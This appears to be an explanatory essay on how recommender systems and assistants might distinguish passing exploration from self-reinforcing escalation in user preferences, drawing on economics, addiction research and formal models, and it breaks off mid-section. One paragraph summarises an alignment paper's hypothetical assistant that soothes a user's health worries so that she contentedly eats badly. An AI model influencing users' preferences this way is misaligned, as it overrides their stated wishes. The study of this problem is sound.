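# Telling temporary exploration from escalation in learned user preferences

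## What separates exploration that settles from escalation?

Preference learners, such as recommender systems and personalised assistants, estimate what a person wants from their clicks, viewing time, purchases, ratings or conversation, and act on that estimate. A move towards newer or stronger material is especially hard for them to interpret, because it may be a trial that soon ends or the start of an escalation in which each step makes the next more likely. Economists and addiction researchers studied the same distinction in drugs, gambling and music long before recommender systems existed.

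An invented example shows why exploration and escalation are hard to tell apart. A woman starts watching true-crime videos. In the first week she picks calm retellings of frauds and art thefts, and by the fifth she is watching murder cases with police footage and crime-scene photographs. Suppose someone rates each video in her log for intensity, from 1 (no violence shown or described) to 5 (graphic footage), and puts the results in a table.

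| Week | Hours watched | Mean intensity | Kinds of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3 |

Nobody could predict week ten from these numbers. Perhaps she wanted to know how grim these videos get, has found out, and will go back to art thefts. Perhaps she will stay at around 4 for years. Or perhaps the videos of week five have made those of week two seem dull, and she will look for something worse.

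The path is not strange. *Choosing the negative*, a study of why people look at such material, uses "morbid curiosity" to mean an interest in death, violence or harm, and explicitly not an unhealthy one. People also make the same choice for different reasons, so two listeners with different motives could have identical logs. Dolan (2026), in *Most people listen to true crime podcasts to learn*, describes research finding that most listeners want to learn something, while people with certain antisocial traits listen more to relax or be entertained.

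### What a preference learner has to go on

YouTube lists its main signals as watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, "not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys. Its homepage relies primarily on watch history. X ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's 2026 feed code removes all hand-written features and uses a single large model that learns from each user's likes, replies and shares.

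These records show what people chose from the items the system offered. By week five, the woman's page already reflected her choices from weeks one to four. If it offered few mild items, her choice of a graphic video is weak evidence that she wanted one. The record of what was offered is often incomplete too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines six months of logs from a news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 471,027 recorded events, but the recommendation logs cover only part of what the app could have shown. The app also asks people to list their interests when they join and lets them revise the list later, but it keeps only the current version, so an analyst cannot see when anyone's stated interests changed.

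A record of users' choices doesn't show whether they enjoyed or regretted them, or why they made them, unless someone asks. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. The host is relying on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. This works well enough for foods that don't tempt people to eat more than they want to.

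Platforms have known about this gap for some time. In an older account of its system, YouTube says it began using viewing time as well as clicks in 2012 because people often clicked on videos they then didn't watch. It reports that views immediately fell by 20%. But people regretted some of the hours they spent watching, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Few people answer, and a model predicts everyone else's ratings.

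Behaviour can be a poor guide to interest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked viewers, in the middle of their feeds, how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for spotting a true interest had a precision of 48.3%, which means that viewers confirmed slightly fewer than half of the interests the rules picked out. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, a large gain, but more than a third of its picks were still wrong. The survey question also concerns the video just watched, so a viewer who reports a good match may still lose interest within a month.

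### Settling and escalation

In research on online platforms, exploration means seeking out new content and accepting uncertainty about it. *User Exploration and Exploitation Behavior Under the Influence of Real-time Interactions* (2025) contrasts it with exploitation, returning to known content for certainty. Exploration can end in several ways. The two that matter most here are settling and escalation, and their definitions need to cover both how the behaviour develops and what causes it.

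Settling is a rise in novelty or intensity that levels off or falls back without outside restraint. The woman's curiosity runs out, the videos disgust her, or she gets bored. The definition excludes outside restraint because if the platform removes the graphic videos in week six, her viewing will level off even if her interest hasn't changed.

Escalation is a continuing rise in intensity or amount in which past consumption itself raises what the person seeks next. Becker and Murphy (1988) use a similar causal criterion in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, where a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now increases their later consumption. They apply the term broadly, with examples that include work, television and religion. A causal effect of past choices on present ones is called state dependence, as distinct from a lasting taste that explains both.

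The two explanations differ in what would have happened if the platform had been down throughout weeks three and four. If the videos the woman watched were making her want more graphic ones, she would have come back wanting milder videos than those she chose in week five. If she had a taste for graphic material all along and was working her way through the catalogue to find it, the outage would only have delayed her finding it.

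A rising curve does not establish escalation, because intensity can climb for months without any feedback in the viewer, as when the recommender keeps offering stronger videos or a gruesome trial is in the news. Feedback may also have driven a rise that later flattens, since Becker and Murphy allow for addictions in which consumption rises fast "only for a while".

Two older ideas, hedonic adaptation and tolerance, may help explain why a rise starts or stops. Hedonic adaptation is the decline in enjoyment of something with repeated or continued exposure. A bored viewer may then leave or look for something stronger. Tolerance is more specific, meaning that a person needs more of a stimulus to get the effect that less of it once gave.

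Sensation seeking is the tendency to pursue novel and intense experiences and accept risk for them. *It matters what you see* cites meta-analytic findings that people who score higher on this trait report more enjoyment of graphic media violence. Such a trait could explain a taste for strong material without any feedback. Preference drift is any change over time in the preferences a system infers, whatever its cause or direction, so the woman's log shows drift under every interpretation.

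### Three patterns that look similar

Some people try something new and stick with it. In YouTube's older account, the system recommended Tyler Oakley's videos to an employee's daughter because other viewers of a channel she liked also watched him. She became such a fan that her parents took her to see him in person. Repetition alone may help a new taste develop. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) discusses the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more the more often we encounter them, and suggests that someone who dislikes sport could come to appreciate it after enough sports videos.

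A user's move to a new stable taste looks like escalation while it is under way. Judged by its course alone, it counts as settling once the rise levels off. But unlike when a trial lapses, the user's interest remains and only the uncertainty has ended, so it would be a mistake for a recommender to stop offering the material.

Other people cycle between interests, watching true crime in March, chess in April, and then true crime again. Each switch produces a burst of novelty but no lasting increase in intensity or amount, so novelty is a poor sign of escalation in these cases. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures novelty in Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing as the share of items in each period that a shopper had not picked in any earlier period. The median was 1.0, meaning that a typical shopper chose only new items in every period, presumably because few people review the same product twice.

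The hardest pattern to distinguish from escalation is growing use that the person endorses. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) discuss economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They argue that listening builds skill, which makes later listening more rewarding. As in escalation, past consumption raises later consumption, and the causal structure may be identical. The difference is that the listener, on reflection, is glad of the change.

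That test has a weakness, because the process it is meant to judge can also produce the endorsement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves this better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. Her later self approves of the outcome, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues argue that the case's formal structure may not determine which self's judgement should count.

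### Intensity, amount and breadth

Intensity is how strong a stimulus is on a stated scale, amount is how much of it a person consumes, and breadth is how many different kinds of item the person chooses in a given period. One can rise without the others. In the invented log, for example, intensity triples while hours stay flat and the range of crimes narrows.

*Short-term cognitive impacts of electronic gaming machines* measures breadth as the number of gambling activities, out of eight, that a person spends money on in a typical month, and depth as the highest frequency of play in any one of them, up to 30 for daily play. Someone who plays only slot machines, every day, scores 1 for breadth and 30 for depth. Someone who tries all eight activities once or twice a month scores 8 for breadth and 2 for depth. Neither score records the size of the stakes, which is what intensity would usually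 mean in gambling.

Researchers do not always keep these measurements apart. *Crossing the Line*, on escalating pornography use, criticizes earlier work for often judging escalation by viewing frequency alone. In *Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use*, Ince, Albertella and colleagues (2024) asked samples of 1,356 and 944 men separately about watching more and about watching more extreme material. The two were associated, at about 0.4 after adjusting for the other variables, but far from interchangeable. The men's other habits were linked to trouble controlling their use mainly through the increase in amount.

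The wording of the questions limits what we can conclude from this. Men rated how often they had gradually watched more extreme pornography "because the porn I watched before was less satisfying". That item combines whether their use changed with why it changed, so a man who had moved to stronger material out of curiosity could not answer it clearly. The people in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* commonly described making up for a dulled response and seldom described exploring. But they were describing use that had become a problem, and people whose curiosity had passed would be unlikely to be in that group.

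### Escalation and harm

The definition of escalation doesn't require harm. Marshall's music lover may be escalating and better off for it. Stigler and Becker contrast this case with heroin, whose use can grow even while the euphoria it produces shrinks. The logged amounts would rise in both cases.

Research on video games provides the best evidence that heavy use and harm are separate. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that sorted online players into groups. "Passionate" players played more than four hours a day and showed little psychological maladjustment, while a "preoccupied" group played much less and reported high anxiety and depression. The World Health Organization's diagnosis accordingly requires distress or significant impairment and does not include tolerance as a criterion. Players increase their hours for many reasons, including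 enjoyment.

Evidence about true crime is thinner. One study in *Do Fans of Violent Stories Show a Higher Potential for Creative Harm*, with 307 participants, looked for a link between true-crime consumption and the ability to invent ways to hurt others. That ability was more strongly linked to fictional horror, other media preferences and low mood. Earlier surveys found that anxiety and fear vary with how much true crime people consume, but *Does true crime content amplify anxiety, fear and distrust* points out that observational studies cannot show whether true crime changes its audience or attracts people who already differ.

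### What each mistake costs

Suppose the woman was only looking around, but the system records graphic violence as a lasting taste and keeps filling her page with it after her curiosity has passed. Milder versions of this mistake are common. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, classed 13% of 1,554 sustained preference histories as fading, and found that assistants built answers around expired interests, such as cruise planning or resin art. An unwanted tip about resin is a nuisance, but unwanted crime-scene photographs are worse.

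A system that wrongly infers a taste can also create it by serving content to match. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, each additional showing of an invented product raised people's rating of its proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. It is uncertain whether violent footage has a similar effect. If the woman's viewing was in fact reinforcing itself, the same response would give her the stronger material that keeps it escalating.

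If the system treats her exploration as escalation and withholds the stronger videos, she loses something she was curious about and would soon have dropped. People with a new taste, or a growing interest they are glad of, lose more. Even a clinical label can be unstable. In a study that Musetti and colleagues cite, the diagnosis of gaming disorder had changed after a year for 60.4% of the participants who had one, although the overall rate of the disorder stayed about the same. Many of the cases were mild, which may explain part of the turnover. Still, a platform that imposed lasting limits based on one such assessment would keep restricting many people after the label no longer fitted them.

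Caution creates its own problems. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change, and each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that the system may do nothing in many settings. How a platform should balance the two mistakes depends on the material and on how often it makes each one. Restriction also makes settling harder to identify. Once the system withholds the stronger videos, a levelling-off in the woman's viewing no longer counts as settling, and the platform can no longer find out whether she would have stopped by herself.

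## Why can the two look the same in a behaviour log?

Exploration and escalation can leave nearly the same record for weeks, and in one case the same record indefinitely. Two small models show how. In both, x is the intensity a person chooses each week, on a scale that starts at 1 and has no upper limit, and t is the week number, starting from zero.

In the discovery model, a viewer has a fixed taste for intensity 5 but doesn't know it yet. She starts at 1, and each week's viewing teaches her enough to close a fifth of the remaining distance:

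x(t) = 5 − 4(0.8)^t

In the chasing model she has no fixed taste. She judges each video against a reference point r, the level of stimulation she has become used to, and wants something a fixed gap g above it. Each week the reference point moves a fraction a of the way towards what she has just watched. Because she always watches at r + g, it rises by a·g:

x(t) = r(t) + g

r(t+1) = r(t) + a·g

This is the simplest form of tolerance, in which she needs a stronger and stronger video to get the same effect. With g = 1, a = 0.6 and r(0) = 0, she starts at 1 and goes up by 0.6 every week.

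| t | Discovery model | Chasing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 4.46 | 6.4 |

The paths never differ by more than 0.24 over the first five weeks, and they nearly meet at t = 4. The bend in the discovery path doesn't help much to tell them apart either, because a straight line through its first five points comes within 0.14 of each one. Ratings of how graphic a video is are rarely exact enough to show differences this small.

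By t = 9 the gap is almost two points, so waiting would be enough to tell the two apart here. But waiting only works if the scale goes high enough to show the gap. On a scale that stops at 5, like the one for the true-crime log, the chasing viewer would reach the top in her eighth week, and her ratings would then stay flat while her appetite kept rising.

### A reference point that recovers

In the chasing model the reference point never falls back by itself, which is hard to believe of most people. Suppose instead that a share d of it wears off each week:

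r(t+1) = (1 − d)·r(t) + a·g

The reference point r stops moving when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, so that d·r = a·g. It therefore settles at a·g/d, and the viewer's choices settle g above it. With a = 0.6, g = 1 and d = 0.2, the reference point settles at 3 and she ends up choosing videos at 4. Her choices level off even though her past viewing caused every step of the rise.

With a raised to 0.8, her reference point settles at 4 and her choices settle at 5. Starting from r = 0, the gap between her choices and 5 shrinks by a fifth each week, so x(t) = 5 − 4(0.8)^t. This is exactly the discovery model's formula for every t. We therefore could not use a log of weekly choices, however long, to tell a viewer who is uncovering a taste she always had from one who is acquiring it by watching.

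The climb goes on for ever only if the reference point never recovers or the gap keeps growing. Suppose the gap the viewer wants grows with what she is used to, so that g = 1 + c·r. With a = 0.8 and d = 0.2, each unit of r loses 0.2 a week to recovery and gains 0.8c from the wider gap. The climb never ends if c is 0.25 or more. At c = 0.2 it ends, but at an intensity of 25, and getting most of the way there takes about a year. Proving that someone's viewing will settle is therefore not very reassuring if it settles at such a high intensity.

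### What happens after a break

A washout is a period without the stimulus, after which researchers measure behaviour again. Suppose each viewer watches up to t = 4 and then stops for five weeks.

The discovering viewer neither learns nor forgets anything during the break, so she comes back at 3.69, the next step on her old path. For the chasing viewer without recovery, the reference point stays at 3.0, and she comes back at 4.0. With recovery (and a = 0.8), the reference point is 2.69 when the break begins and shrinks to 0.88. She comes back at 1.88, milder than what she chose at t = 2, and then repeats the climb.

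So a break distinguishes the two viewers whose logs were identical, but not the pair in the table, who both resume where they left off. A sharp drop on return is evidence that a viewer's reference point had risen and then recovered during the break, although some people may just be easing themselves back in. The lack of a drop doesn't rule out escalation, because the viewer whose reference point never recovers, and who keeps escalating without end, also resumes where they left off.

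### People who differ and people who change

Real logs pool data from many people, which can create the appearance of feedback. Suppose half of a service's viewers choose a graphic video nine weeks in ten, the other half one week in ten, and nothing they watch changes their preferences. Of those who chose a graphic video last week, 82% will choose one again this week, compared with 18% of those who chose a mild one. An analyst who didn't know about the two groups could easily conclude that watching a graphic video makes people more likely to choose another.

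*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) uses urns to show why past behaviour can predict later behaviour. Each person draws a ball in every period, and a red ball means the event happens. If people's urns hold different mixes and everyone puts the ball back, past draws predict later ones without affecting them, which Heckman called spurious state dependence. If all the urns start out the same but every red draw adds more red balls, past draws do change later ones. In another version, some of the balls are swapped at random between draws, whatever colour came up. A person's record then helps to predict the next draw, but less and less as it ages. A taste that shifts because of a new friend or a notorious trial would behave this way.

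Heckman's remedy is to follow each person over time and give everyone their own baseline. An analysis that pools people without separate baselines overstates the effect of past choices, because the people most inclined to do something have also done it more often before. Heckman applied this to the employment of married women. Earlier work raised the chance of later work for women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for hidden differences, but the effect looked weak for younger women. Cruder methods dramatically overstated the effect. The hidden differences also faded with time, so a single permanent baseline per person was not quite right.

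Long histories help less than one would hope. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Now suppose there are many urns whose contents never change, with the share of red spread evenly from none to all. The average chance of two reds in a row is again one third, and the two set-ups also give the same probability for every longer sequence.

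Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, prove for shopping records that choice data alone can never rule out that differences in taste alone explain the purchases. In their smallest example, two shoppers, each representing half of a population, choose between two brands three times. One buys A, A, A and the other buys A, B, B. Between none and three quarters of the later purchases could be due to loyalty, meaning that the shopper would have chosen differently after a different previous purchase.

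Prices can narrow that range. Suppose that on the second occasion B was expensive for the first shopper and cheap for the other, and that on the third it was cheap for both. If an old price does not directly affect a new choice, the two halves of the population should respond alike on the third occasion, yet each repeats its last brand. Loyalty then has to explain both purchases. Under assumptions like this, Kong and colleagues find that loyalty accounts for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the grocery categories they studied, which is still a very wide range.

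Records that begin in the middle of someone's history add another error, because the analyst doesn't know what state the person was in when the log began. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, find that this error can distort the estimated effect of past choices by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Their correction assumes that prices and choices have already reached an equilibrium, which is reasonable for brands that people have been buying for years, but not for a woman who started watching true crime five weeks ago and is of interest because her viewing hasn't settled.

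An accidental disruption, such as a shortage, can sometimes reveal a difference between shoppers that their purchase statistics don't show. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, simulated two sets of shoppers, one with strong brand preferences and no inertia, the other with weaker preferences and some inertia. Both repeated their last brand about 65% of the time. The difference appeared only when a simulated shortage made some of them switch. Those without inertia went straight back to their old brands, while the others took several weeks.

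Hurricanes caused shortages of bottled water, or at least a rush on it, and people then bought brands they didn't normally buy. Among 1,430 households, the average rate of repeating a brand fell from 66.1% on the last trip before the storm to 60.0% during it. On the first trip afterwards, 68.2% of choices matched the brand from before the storm, so the forced switch had no detectable lasting effect. But when Levine and Seiler fitted a standard choice model to purchases in the same category, they did find an effect of past choices. Sticking to a brand of water is very different from wanting stronger videos, so the null result can't be assumed to hold for videos. The disagreement between the methods is more worrying, because an analyst with only the ordinary log would have had only the standard model.

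### Learning a taste and changing it

Even a firm finding of state dependence would not establish escalation, because past viewing also causes later viewing in the discovery model. There, the viewer finds out that she might like intensity 3 by watching intensity 2. Her preferred intensity stays fixed while she discovers it, whereas the chasing viewer's preferred intensity shifts as she watches content closer to it.

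The two viewers would react differently to videos that neither of them chose. The discovering viewer would have liked a video at 5 in her first week, because her taste was the same then. The viewer with the recovering reference point wanted a 1 that week, so a 5 would have been far too much. At t = 9, they differ about mild videos. The discovering viewer likes a video at 2 as much as ever, but it is now well below the other viewer's reference point of 3.46.

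A log of free choices contains neither comparison, because both viewers choose the same videos in the same order. Ratings would help a little, but someone who has found videos she prefers may also rate the old ones lower by contrast with them, and her ratings would then look like those of someone whose taste had changed.

Economists who study shopping can often rule out learning by assuming that the mix of responses in the population is stable over time, as Kong and colleagues do in one of their restrictions. That assumption fails when a user develops a new interest.

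### Choices from a page that somebody else filled

A viewer with no preferences can appear to escalate. If she picks videos at random from her homepage, and the share of graphic videos on it rises from 20% in the first week to 80% in the fifth, the share of graphic videos she watches will also rise from about 20% to about 80%.

According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the standard analysis of choices assumes that the researcher knows which options each person had. Without that knowledge, a choice reflects both the person's preferences and the options available.

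Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, use an example about pets to show how choice records can mislead when the options depend on the person. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose the dog 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the options changes neither figure. But cat people usually see only a cat and a dog, while dog people usually see a fish as well. In the pooled records, people choose the dog 50% of the time when there is no fish and 70% of the time when there is one. If everyone saw the same options, the figure would be 62.5% with or without the fish. The fish seems to make people more likely to choose a dog only because dog people see it more often.

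If a system shows the most graphic videos to people who already lean towards them, an analyst may wrongly conclude that the videos created the taste. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when both the options and the preferences vary from person to person, the pooled records can take any pattern, even if everyone chooses consistently. They also found that estimates from unadjusted hotel bookings overstated how much people care about price, because the search results had often already matched the guests' other tastes and the guests then chose the cheapest.

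One correction is to give more weight to choices from pages the recommender was unlikely to show that person, so that the data look more as they would if pages did not depend on the person. This requires the information the recommender used to fill each page, which the platform has but outside researchers seldom do.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the viewing of two million Netflix users across roughly 7,000 titles. They compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not. Of the difference in viewing, 51.3% came from the recipients' greater existing interest in the title, 41.9% from recommendations working better on them than they would on others, and 6.8% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. Although this last share is small, showing a title to an average user still tripled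 the chance that they would watch it.

These estimates rest on the assumption that variation in recommendations is unrelated to taste once the model accounts for the user, the title and the viewing history. To check the model, the researchers ran an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. The results had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions of how people would switch between titles. The model lets users' tastes change with what they have watched, but Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating state dependence from lasting differences. A preference learner can predict the next choice very well without identifying the reason for it.

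### Who is left in the average

Lasting differences between people produce persistence, but they produce a rise in average intensity only if milder viewers are more likely to leave. Suppose 50 viewers always watch at intensity 2 and another 50 always watch at 4, and a fifth of the remaining mild viewers leave each week. The average rises from 3.0 at the start to 3.42 after four weeks and 3.76 after nine. This rise bends like the discovery curve, even though no viewer has changed.

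A site's log can also miss escalation when users leave. If the users whose appetite for strong material grows fastest move to a site with stronger material, the average strength of what people view on the first site may stay level or fall.

In records of how often people post online, *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) found that users who stayed were significantly more active than the overall average suggested. A separate distortion made the average number of posts climb steeply during each group's first calendar year, and measuring time from each user's own start helped smooth out the climb. The same realignment would be an obvious first step for any log of a new interest, but it can't supply the later weeks of people who left. Those weeks matter a good deal for this question, because an interest that faded and one the person pursued elsewhere both appear as a blank.

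### Choosing more than one wants

So far each viewer has wanted what she chose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan drop that assumption too, without supposing that the platform is greedy. Their platform tries to make its users happy but can't see whether they are.

Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants to go on, and a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, which then carries on regardless. They call p the content's "moreishness". An item is worth v while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. On average,

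length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough.

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 1/2 and p = 0, a session lasts two items and has a net value of 2. If the platform improves its content so that interest lasts longer, raising q to 2/3, sessions grow to three items and their net value rises to 3. If it instead makes the content more moreish, raising p to 1/2, sessions also grow to three items, but their net value falls to 1. The platform can't tell from session length which change it has made.

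If it keeps going in the second direction, sessions reach four items at p = 2/3, where their value is zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self, which decides whether to visit, stops visiting. In the log, sessions get steadily longer and then stop. Someone who has quit in disgust at her own habit may look exactly like someone whose curiosity has run out.

Some platforms aim for long-term retention rather than session length. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that Netflix's recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings because they are proxies for retention. In the two-selves model, staying is better evidence than watching because it reflects the considered decision. But it doesn't reveal a gradual decline. The viewer in the example keeps coming back while the value of her sessions falls from 2 to almost 0, and she leaves only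 at the last step.

This model doesn't include tolerance, because each session's content comes from an unchanging mix and the user herself never changes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that models of addiction, by contrast, add an effect of past consumption on later enjoyment. Regret and escalation are therefore separate problems, and a person may regret spending the same two hours every evening for years without any escalation.

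Asking people is the most direct way to find out. In the example, users of the improved service would say they wanted three items and watched three, while users of the moreish one would say they wanted two. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest checking whether longer sessions go together with fewer visits, and counting how many people leave when the platform suggests a pause, since those who are still interested will mostly carry on.

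### What more data can settle

Dropout is the easiest obstacle to reduce by collecting more data. A platform can follow everyone from their first week and contact a sample of those who leave, although people who moved on to sites with stronger content may be the least likely to answer. Longer individual histories also help by ruling out the most obvious cases where differences between people are mistaken for changes within a person. Separating the two completely still requires assumptions, and the usual ones suit settled habits better than new ones.

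A complete record of what each page contained would help a lot in separating the viewer's taste from what the system supplied, provided the system sometimes offered milder videos to her, or to people like her, in the fifth week. If it never did, there are no such choices to give extra weight to, and the only way to get them is to deliberately change what the system shows. Measuring regret requires asking viewers questions rather than recording their clicks.

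When learning and a changing taste follow the same curve, more weeks of the same log can't tell them apart. Something has to change the viewing, whether it's an experimenter or an outside event such as a storm. The break described earlier would distinguish the discovering viewer from the one whose reference point recovers. If the reference point doesn't recover during a break, a week of mild videos might still distinguish the two. If it follows her viewing down as well as up, one week at intensity 1 pulls it from 3.0 to 1.8, and her next free choice is 2.8 instead of 4.0. After the same week, the discovering viewer goes back to about 3.7.

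## Does fading enjoyment push people towards stronger stimuli?

Most pleasures fade with repetition. Researchers have documented this well, but they have seldom measured how strong a stimulus people choose next. In the studies that do record choices, people often take a break or switch to something else.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

Hedonic adaptation covers both the fading of a particular pleasure and people's drift back towards their usual level of happiness after a major life change. Frederick and Loewenstein's *Hedonic adaptation* (1999) defines both as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good or bad circumstances, and reviews areas as different as bereavement, food and erotic images.

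*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), the best-known study of life events, compared 22 lottery winners, 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won, and 29 people left paralysed by recent accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. Curmei and colleagues summarise it as finding that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness. That is fair for the winners, but the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group.

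The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend (3.33 against 3.82), a less famous result that matters more for escalation. A raised reference point would have this effect, because small pleasures seem smaller next to a huge one. But the groups were tiny, and they may have differed from the start, since nobody had measured the same people before the win or the accident. The study also didn't examine whether the winners sought bigger thrills.

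Later researchers used national surveys to follow the same people for years. In German data, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) found that people were on average only briefly happier after marrying, but some stayed happier and others ended up less happy than before. Lucas (2007) found that people's life satisfaction dropped when they became disabled and recovered little afterwards. Adaptation to life events is therefore often incomplete, and its average speed poorly predicts how fast any one person will adapt.

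### Pleasures that fade in minutes

The fading of a particular pleasure is closer to what a recommender deals with. Curmei and colleagues collect several experiments in which people rated their enjoyment on a 100-point scale. The first three rows below come from these experiments.

| What people rated | Exposure | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker they had chosen | 3 days | 4.5 of 100 points |
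| A song | from 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 of 100 points |
| A painting | three viewings of 15 seconds | about 12 of 100 points |
| The photographs they liked best from a set | ten showings of 5 seconds | about 6 of 30 points |

The last row is from *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* (Yartsev, John and Ayduk, 2025), in which 104 people repeatedly viewed the photographs they had each rated most positively. Their pleasure started at about 20 out of 30 and fell by 0.63 points with each showing. The declines in the table are substantial, but the exposures lasted from seconds to days, whereas the woman in the true-crime example has been watching for five weeks. The ratings also don't show whether anyone would have chosen a stronger song or painting.

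People differ a good deal in how quickly they tire of things. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes three groups, in which enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or drops quickly. In the photograph experiment, anxious people lost about 0.80 points per showing and people with few anxiety symptoms lost about 0.47. *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing* reports that people who initially liked a smell found it less pleasant over 20 presentations, and that those who liked it most at first mostly showed the largest declines. This last pattern may be partly statistical, because people who give an unusually high first rating tend to give a more ordinary one next time.

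Enjoyment doesn't always fade. *Beauty at a glance* found that pleasure held steady for as long as the stimulus lasted, over exposures of 1 to 30 seconds. In the mere-exposure effect, liking increases with repeated exposure. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), on music streaming, describes an inverted U in which liking rises over the first few exposures, peaks and then declines. This pattern would reconcile the mere-exposure effect with fading enjoyment.

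The way liking is measured may also affect whether it appears to grow or decline. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, studies that find growing liking usually show the stimulus several times before asking for a judgement, while studies that find a decline ask after each showing. Monitoring one's own consumption can speed up the decline. In a study described in *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015), people who had to count their swallows while eating lost their enjoyment faster. A platform that asks for a rating after every video might therefore cause some of the boredom it measures.

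Graphic footage also produces fear or disgust. Yartsev and colleagues found that unpleasant feelings faded with repetition too, but more slowly than pleasant ones. Therapists rely on this fading when they treat phobias by gradually exposing patients to stronger versions of what they fear. A patient who progresses from drawings of spiders to live ones can bear more than before. Similarly, the woman might move on to grimmer videos because they no longer frighten her, even if she enjoys the mild ones as much as ever.

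### Breaks, variety and memory

Time away often restores enjoyment, but not on a fixed schedule. Redden describes one study in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. In another, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, and their enjoyment had barely recovered three weeks later unless the researchers asked them to recall other musicians they had heard in the meantime. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) found in *Variety Amnesia* that this kind of recall helped with three types of stimuli, and that people didn't think of past variety unprompted.

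If remembering other music can restore a song's appeal, the decline can't be purely physical. This effect of memory also makes a washout harder to interpret. If a viewer still finds her old videos dull after a three-week break, her reference point may not have recovered, or she may just remember having watched many of them.

Slowing down also helps people keep enjoying something. People tired of a massage less quickly when it had breaks, although people said beforehand that they would prefer no breaks. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) reports three experiments in which people preferred a variety of stimuli to repetitions of one they liked better when the stimuli followed each other continuously, but preferred the repetitions when the pace was slower. A feed that plays similar videos back to back could therefore make people switch, and then record the switch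 as a change of taste.

Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky (2012) review experimental evidence that variety also helps people sustain gains in happiness over longer periods. But it can increase consumption, even without stronger stimuli. In one experiment that Redden describes, people ate over 40% more when a four-course meal had a different food in each course than when every course was the same.

### Stop, pause, switch or move up

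A viewer who enjoys her usual true crime videos less can give up the genre, take a break, switch to a different kind of case at the same intensity, or move to stronger videos. Only the last raises intensity, and even that may be a brief trial rather than escalation.

Whether it makes sense to switch to a different stimulus or a stronger one depends on why enjoyment has faded. Redden separates two processes with the example of someone drinking lemonade on a hot day. In habituation, her attention wanders from the taste to the sounds and people around her. In adaptation, her senses adjust their reference point, so lemonade and all other drinks taste less sweet. If only habituation has occurred, a different drink of the same sweetness is enough. Adaptation gives her a reason to want more sugar, because equally sweet drinks have become dull too. Drug tolerance may be a more serious case of the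 same problem.

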